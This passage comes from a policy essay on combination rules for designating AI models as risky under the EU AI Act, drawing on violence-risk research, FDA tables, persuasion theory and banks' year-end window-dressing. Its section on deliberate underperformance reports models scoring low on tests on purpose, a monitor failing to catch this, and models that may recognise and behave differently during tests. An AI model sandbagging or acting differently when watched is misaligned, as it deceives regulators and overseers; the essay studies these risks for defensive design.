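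There appears to be no published trial of the whole protocol, so the case for it rests on tests of its parts. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes one such test from the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews so that interviewers rated six traits separately before giving an overall intuitive rating. The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old general impressions had. The intuitive rating, which had been useless under the old system, did as well as the sum. This gives some support for keeping a final human judgment, though the evidence is Kahneman's own account of a single army.

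#### Structured professional judgment

The largest body of evidence comes from predicting violence. Psychologists who assess prisoners and patients once relied on overall impressions. Many now use structured professional judgment, in which the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors that research has linked to violence, considers anything unusual about the person, and gives a final rating of low, moderate or high. The method has no fixed weights or cut-off, so the task closely resembles designation under the AI Act.

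Fixed lists seem to help. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies, with 45,673 judgments, that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgment. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. The finding matters because an earlier review of reviews, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found that two thirds of the original studies dated from the 1980s or before and that 89% had serious flaws.

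Viljoen and colleagues tested the summed scores, but the assessor's final rating is the part that resembles an official's verdict. Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, compared the two in 69 samples with 10,871 people. She measured the probability that a person who later did what the tool was meant to predict had scored higher than one who did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The final ratings (0.701) and the sums (0.698) performed about equally well. But among people with the same sum, a higher final rating still went with about twice the odds of the behaviour. The assessors had apparently noticed something that the sum left out, though it did not make them more accurate overall.

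So human judgment after a structured rating does little harm to accuracy on average, which is better than experts did against formulas in hiring. Changing a finished score is riskier. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, a recent review of research on sexual offending, reports that clinicians who adjust the result of a scoring formula tend to make it less accurate.

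Agreement between raters falls more than accuracy does. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, 25 staff rated 73 psychiatric patients with a short checklist. Their agreement was good on the summed score but only fair on the final choice of low, moderate or high risk. This is a real drawback for a regulator that has to treat companies equally.

Two further findings should lower expectations. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, studies by a tool's own designers report results about twice as good as independent studies do. And in a review of 73 samples, only 41% of the people rated high risk for violence went on to commit it, while 9% of those rated low risk did. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss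 is at least one and a half times as bad, it is right to act on a 41% chance. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off for acting is 10%, and even the low-risk group is only just below that.

#### The drug regulator's table

The FDA weighs benefits against risks every time it decides on a new drug, and a 2012 law required it to do so in a structured way. Its reviewers fill in a table with four rows: the condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks with any plan to manage them. The table has one column for the evidence and its uncertainties and another for the reviewers' conclusions and reasons. A written summary then explains how these led to the decision. The agency decided against requiring weights or a score.

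The table makes reviewers separate what they know from what they conclude, so a reader can accept the evidence on a side effect and still dispute how much it should count. It also has places for benefits and existing alternatives, which the AI Act's seven criteria lack, but it still provides no rule for combining these considerations into a decision. The table has proved useful for explaining decisions, but no experiment appears to have compared how reviewers judge the same drug file with and without it, so nobody knows whether it makes them agree more or decide better.

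### Objections and replies

#### False precision

In its guidance *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, the Treasury of the Australian Capital Territory prefers words to scores because scoring may give an "overly positive view" of an analysis's accuracy and rigour. The British government is also wary of multi-criteria analysis. It lets departments use the method to narrow down a long list of spending options, but requires a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

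The worry is justified when an agency publishes 2.52 without saying how easily it could have been 2.48. But replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the problem. Under the Australian method, officials still give each criterion a "relative importance", the kind of weighting the British guide calls invalid, and nobody can test how sensitive the result is to a phrase. It is better to publish the range of weights over which the answer holds, and to give no number where the evidence can't support one, as Anterola and colleagues did for biology.

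#### Contested values

Weights express values, and people disagree about values. Figueira and colleagues hold that, in their methods, decision-makers construct the weights during the analysis and have no "true value" in mind beforehand. Different questions might have produced different weights.

I find this convincing, and it means elicited weights shouldn't be presented as a scientific finding. But an official who makes an overall assessment also applies values, which stay hidden. The regulator can run the calculation separately with the weights of companies, security experts and consumer groups. If a model gets the same answer with every set of weights, the dispute about values doesn't affect the decision. If the answers differ, someone with political authority has to choose, but the choice is made openly.

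#### Hidden framing

Choices made before anyone assigns weights can determine the result. If the analyst raises the top of the reach scale from 100 million users to a billion, the swing from bottom to top is larger and should get more points. Keeping the old weight would understate the importance of reach, even though no one had decided that it should count for less.

The choice of baseline can have a bigger effect. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A model that made cybercrime 1% worse would add $5 billion of harm a year using the $500 billion baseline, but $166 million using the FBI figure. Only the first total exceeds the $1 billion damage threshold in California law, although that threshold applies to a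 single incident, not a yearly total.

No procedure can remove framing, but a regulator can have one team choose the scales and baselines and another supply the ratings. It can also publish the results under more than one baseline. Outsiders who object to the frame can then recalculate the result using a different one.

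## How parties argue and adapt to win the answer they want

Having one team choose the scales and another supply the ratings guards against framing inside the regulator. But the company under assessment also wants a particular answer, and it usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does. It can stress the criteria that favour it, choose a flattering way to measure a criterion, or change the product or the data to get a different rating.

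Changing a product to avoid designation can be what the legislator wanted. A developer that removes a model's hacking tools has reduced a risk if the removal is permanent, but not if it lasts only for the week of the test.

### What each rule leaves open

The combination rule determines which of these tactics work. The table assumes that the company wants a no.

| Rule for a yes | Does stressing some criteria help? | What the company must re-measure or change |
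|---|---|---|
| Any criterion met | no | every criterion that the model meets |
| All criteria met | no | any one criterion |
| Weighted score | only before someone fixes the weights | whichever ratings are cheapest to lower |
| Veto | no | the deciding rating |
| Presumption | yes, in the rebuttal | the one measured fact |
| Overall assessment | yes | unclear |

Model C, the invented popular chatbot, exceeds the threshold under the equal-weight mean by only 0.1, so its provider could avoid a yes by lowering any one rating by a point. The easiest way is probably to switch off image input, which lowers the rating for range without reducing the chatbot's huge reach. Under an "any" rule, the provider would have to lower reach, training scale and range, and it can't undo the training. This makes the "any" rule the hardest of these to game, although it also produces the most false yeses.

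### Two arguments out of five

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) analyzes how a listener should treat someone who chooses which facts to present. Suppose an acquaintance who knows how ten people will vote tells you that three of them support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would probably conclude that A is ahead. If the acquaintance is campaigning for A, you would suspect that those three were the only supporters he could find.

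In the main example, an applicant wants a regulator to accept a request. Five aspects of the case are each favourable or unfavourable, independently and with equal probability, which gives 32 equally likely cases. The regulator wants to accept only if at least three aspects are favourable, which is true in 16 of the 32 cases. The applicant knows whether each aspect is favourable but has time to prove only two favourable ones. It can't forge proof, but it can stay silent about the other aspects.

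The regulator has to decide in advance which pairs of proven aspects will persuade it.

| Pairs that persuade the regulator | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| any two | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| one from {1, 2, 3} and one from {4, 5} | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| two neighbours, such as 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| two from the same group, {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The second row is an addition to their example. It resembles Brazil's data protection guidance, which requires one feature from each of two lists.

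If any two favourable aspects are enough, an applicant wrongly gets a yes in all ten cases where it has exactly two. Requiring both aspects to come from the same group prevents six of these mistakes. It rejects no one who deserves a yes, because there are only two groups and an applicant with three favourable aspects must have at least two in one of them. An applicant who offers aspects 1 and 4, which are in different groups, therefore reveals that it has only two favourable aspects. Under the "any two" rule, the same pair could come from an applicant with two favourable aspects or from one with all five.

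Every rule makes at least four errors. To accept a case with exactly three favourable aspects, the regulator must find at least one of its three pairs of favourable aspects persuasive, and will then wrongly accept the case in which only that pair is favourable. Each pair appears in three of the ten cases with exactly three favourable aspects, so three persuasive pairs cover at most nine of them. That leaves at least one wrong rejection, which makes at least four errors when added to the three wrong acceptances. Two persuasive pairs lead to at least six errors, and four pairs lead to four wrong acceptances.

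#### Applying the model to AI

Suppose a regulator wants to exempt a model when at least three of the five criteria in the invented example are unmet, but requires the provider to prove only that two are unmet. Only Model A should be exempt, but all three providers can find two unmet criteria, so accepting any two exempts all three models. The regulator could instead require both criteria to come from the same group. If the groups are {autonomy, training scale, range} and {capability, reach}, only Model A's provider can find such a pair. If capability, autonomy and reach are grouped together, all three models are exempt again.

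The two groupings perform equally well on average over the 32 cases because the example treats the criteria as independent. Real criteria overlap, and when two overlapping criteria are in the same group, the provider can present one argument as two. The AI Act's overlapping criteria of parameters, data and computation can't all go in separate groups if there are only two, so a regulator should merge them into one before grouping.

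In a second example from Glazer and Rubinstein, an applicant has taken two unrelated tests and wants to prove that its average percentile is at least 50, but it can show only one result. If the regulator accepts any result above the 50th percentile, it makes a mistake in a quarter of cases. The best rule is to demand a result in the top third, which reduces mistakes to a sixth of cases. When a company chooses which test to report, the regulator should require a better result than it would on a test it had picked itself.

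These rules are useful only when the regulator can't examine everything. If the applicant could prove three aspects, the regulator could require proof of any three and make no mistakes. The Commission must consider all seven of the AI Act's criteria and could ask for evidence on each, which is better than any restriction on arguments. The model also takes the facts as fixed, so it doesn't cover a company that changes them.

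### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Researchers have observed banks changing the facts on which they are judged. The systemic-importance scores of global banks have relied mainly on year-end data, so a bank can lower its score by cutting some of its business in December and rebuilding it in January, a practice supervisors call window-dressing.

It is hard to prove that banks shrink at year-end to lower their G-SIB scores, because business slows then anyway and other rules also use year-end data. To address this, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) compared banks near a score threshold with banks far from one, before and after the capital requirements took effect in 2016. Crossing a threshold raises a bank's capital requirement by 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, so banks near one have more to gain from shrinking. The study used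 data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022.

The groups behaved broadly alike before 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold made significantly larger year-end cuts in over-the-counter derivatives, which are financial contracts agreed privately between two parties. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of cuts to the scoring system, which is around 5% of global activity and half of the year-end fall. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), puts the share of global activity at 3% to 5%. The €30 trillion is the face value used to calculate payments under the contracts, so the money at stake is far smaller.

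These derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score, but a small change in them can change the result for a bank near a cut-off. Suppose a bank scores 131 when the cut-off is 130, and holds 3% of the world's derivatives, or 300 basis points. They contribute 300 × 6.67%, or 20 points, to its score. If the bank reduces them by a tenth for a few days around the reporting date, it loses about 2 points and avoids designation.

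Some banks may have escaped in this way. Garcia and others, cited by Naylor and colleagues, compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates for the neighbouring quarters. They estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks faced lower capital requirements because of year-end cuts, and that three of these avoided designation. The estimates don't prove the motive for each cut.

#### The Basel Committee's response

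In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" and asked for comments on measures to reduce it. The main proposal was to use averages over the year for most of the score's indicators, according to BusinessLive's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024). The Committee considered daily, month-end and quarter-end averages and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

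Temporary cuts can lower a quarter-end average much more than a daily average. A bank that cuts a business by 10% for five days lowers its daily average for the year by only about 0.14%. With a quarter-end average, it could make the same cut on only four dates a year and lower the reported figure by the full 10%.

Evidence from another bank rule, which limits borrowing, suggests that averaging works. Under that rule, banks in the EU could report quarter-end figures, while banks in some other places had to report daily averages. A 2022 study that Naylor and colleagues cite found that the EU banks withdrew from the market for repos (short-term loans secured on assets such as bonds) significantly more at the end of each quarter.

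GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial industry associations whose members would bear the cost of reporting more data, replied that the proposal did not rest on "robust evidence" of window-dressing. This objection is reasonable for the findings on repos, which Naylor and colleagues treat cautiously. It is much less convincing for derivatives, where the results held up under many checks. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October and opened a consultation on the scoring method as a whole.

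### Two worries about AI

For AI regulation, researchers have so far described what companies could do rather than what they have done.

#### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a convenient interpretation of risk. It is easiest where providers assess themselves, as they often do under the AI Act. For example, a provider can collect little data, observe no harm and report a zero probability of harm.

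A regulator can reverse the incentive to collect little data by asking for a cautious upper estimate of the rate of harm, an option Gasiola and colleagues discuss. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For a service with ten million conversations a year, finding no harm in 1,000 gives an upper estimate of 0.3%, or 30,000 harmful conversations a year. Finding none in a million lowers it to 30 a year. The provider therefore has a reason to check more conversations, since doing so can lower its estimate.

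Gasiola and colleagues give no example of a provider that has hacked its risk rating, but their argument about incentives is plausible because a lower classification brings fewer duties.

#### Deliberate underperformance

Hobbhahn and colleagues, who proposed the four-test formula in a study for the Joint Research Centre, worry that a company might make its model do badly on the tests. It could train the model to do worse on all of them, or only on the one that lowers the score most. It could also leave the model unchanged but test it with poor instructions or tools, which they call underelicitation.

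The proposed minimum of 65% on MMLU-Pro, the broad exam, would make it easier for a model to escape regulation by scoring lower. Under the full formula, OpenAI's o3-mini would have stayed above the cut-off set by GPT-4o even with a zero on that exam, because its other results were so good. With the minimum, o3-mini would have escaped if its score of 79.2% had fallen by only about 15 percentage points.

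Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter much of this, since companies use the same tests to advertise their models. That is probably true of a general chatbot, but less so of a specialist model whose buyers don't care about exam questions. A company could also give the regulator a weaker version than the one it advertises. The study therefore proposes several other safeguards:

- The regulator specifies exactly how to run each test.
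- Companies may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score.
- Statistical checks and whistleblowers help to detect cheating.
- The regulator may keep some test questions hidden.
- If the regulator gets a much better result using the company's stated method, the regulator's result counts.

Exact instructions work well for question-and-answer tests but less well for agents, which act through tools, because a tester can set up an agent poorly in many more ways.

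The study gives no example of a company deliberately scoring low for a regulator. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-6 Astra did worse on questions when told to, and the monitor usually failed to detect it, but this shows only that a model can score low on purpose. In the best-known case of a company choosing which version to test, the company wanted a high score. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation in a public chatbot ranking, where it came second, but the version people could download was different. A company that wanted a low score could also test a different version from the one it releases.

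### Officials can choose the answer first

An official who has already decided can use an open list as a company does, by citing the criteria that support her decision. If the AI Act's seven criteria were independent and each was equally likely to point either way, she could cite at least three for a yes and at least three for a no in 70 of the 128 possible cases, or 55%. If the three measures of training scale always agreed, she could still do so in 31% of cases.

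There is little direct evidence that officials choose an outcome first and then fit the criteria to it, because nobody can observe when they made up their minds. Trademark judges' ratings of individual factors tend to match their verdicts, but honest judging could produce much of that pattern. American regulators applied the same ten factors to financial companies under guidance that changed with the administration. This suggests that political priorities influence how officials use an open list of factors, although new governments may also have honest reasons for changing the method.

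Officials also face outside pressure. In August 2025, President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. Many of the largest AI developers are American. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" designate a model but doesn't have to, so if it gave in to such a threat, it could decline to open a case, and outsiders would have no decision to examine.

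A formula makes it harder for officials to tailor a decision to a particular company, but they can still choose the weights or the reference model with that company in mind. Because those choices affect every company, other companies are more likely to notice and object.

### Does a vague rule deter gaming?

Defenders of open lists argue that a company can't aim just below a number it doesn't know. The bank evidence partly supports them, because the banks closest to known thresholds adapted most. If the bank with a score of 131 knows that the cut-off is 130, lowering its score by 2 points changes a certain yes into a certain no. If it thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 160, the same change reduces the chance of a yes by only about 3 percentage points, which may not be worth the trouble.

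But vagueness also gives companies more reason to pay lawyers to influence the answer, since they can't calculate it themselves. It weakens the incentive to make useful changes, because a developer doesn't know which improvement would be enough. Regulators can discourage small manipulations more openly by making duties rise gradually with the score, so that lowering the score by 2 points reduces a company's duties only slightly, whatever its starting score.

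The AI Act is only partly vague, since developers know the thresholds for computation and number of business users. The Commission has apparently not yet used the seven criteria, so nobody can tell whether their vagueness has deterred anyone.

Theory suggests that the regulator should be unpredictable about what it checks. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the applicant's case depends on two aspects, and the regulator can check at most one. Suppose the regulator exempts a model only if its capability and reach are both low. If the regulator always checks reach, a dangerous model with few users always gets through. If the provider first states its claims and the regulator then tosses a coin to decide which to check, the regulator catches that model half the time without disadvantaging honest providers.

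In their 2006 model, where the applicant chooses the evidence, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that leaving the answer itself to chance never helps the regulator. A regulator could therefore publish how it combines the ratings and keep the test questions and inspection dates secret. The proof doesn't cover companies that change their products, so an uncertain cut-off could still have some benefit.

### Which remedies work against which tactic

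Fixing the criteria and the combination rule before seeing the case stops both sides from choosing afterwards which criteria to emphasize. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, for yes-or-no decisions with finitely many possible cases, the best rule can hold even if the regulator is free to change its mind after hearing the argument, but that this can fail when there are three possible answers. Fixing the rule does little to stop parties from changing the product to get the answer they want. Banks, for example, could window-dress because they knew the reporting date years ahead.

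An official who must give written reasons on each criterion cannot ignore an inconvenient one, but she can still rate it to match her conclusion. Her reasons are more informative if she files them before anyone discusses the final answer. It would also help to require her to name the criterion that counts most against her decision and explain why it was not enough. This is a realistic requirement, since judges in fair use cases often acknowledge the factors that count against their decisions.

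Of these remedies, only outside measurement directly addresses flattering measurements and temporary changes. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced pollution during them. Outside researchers who measured the exhaust on the road found far more pollution, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. An AI regulator could similarly buy ordinary access to a released model and compare it with the version its developer submitted. It could also compare the model's results on public and hidden questions of similar difficulty. If the model does much worse on the public ones, the developer may have trained it to fail them.

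Hidden tests have limits too. A regulator needs skilled staff and computing power to test frontier models, and a model that can recognise tests may behave differently during them. Providers also can't assess their own models with questions they can't see. The regulator could use public tests for the provider's first report and hidden ones for spot checks.

Publishing past decisions would make favouritism riskier, because a company or a critic could point to a similar model that got a different answer. It would also show companies roughly where the cut-off lies and which arguments succeeded. Revealing the successful arguments is mostly good, since honest applicants learn what evidence to bring. To limit gaming, the regulator could publish the ratings and reasons but withhold the test questions and the exact methods it used to detect cheating.

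A reviewer with no stake in the answer can catch both a company's selective evidence and an official's selective reasons. To be independent, the reviewer has to be free of the interested parties' control over appointments and money. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's advisory group, and a testing firm that gets most of its income from one laboratory has a similar problem. The reviewer should also rate the evidence before learning the original answer, since a reviewer who already knows it may look for reasons to agree.

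A reviewer that handles only companies' appeals will never see the models that got through by gaming the rules. To find them, it would have to re-examine a random sample of "no" outcomes, including models for which the regulator never opened a case.
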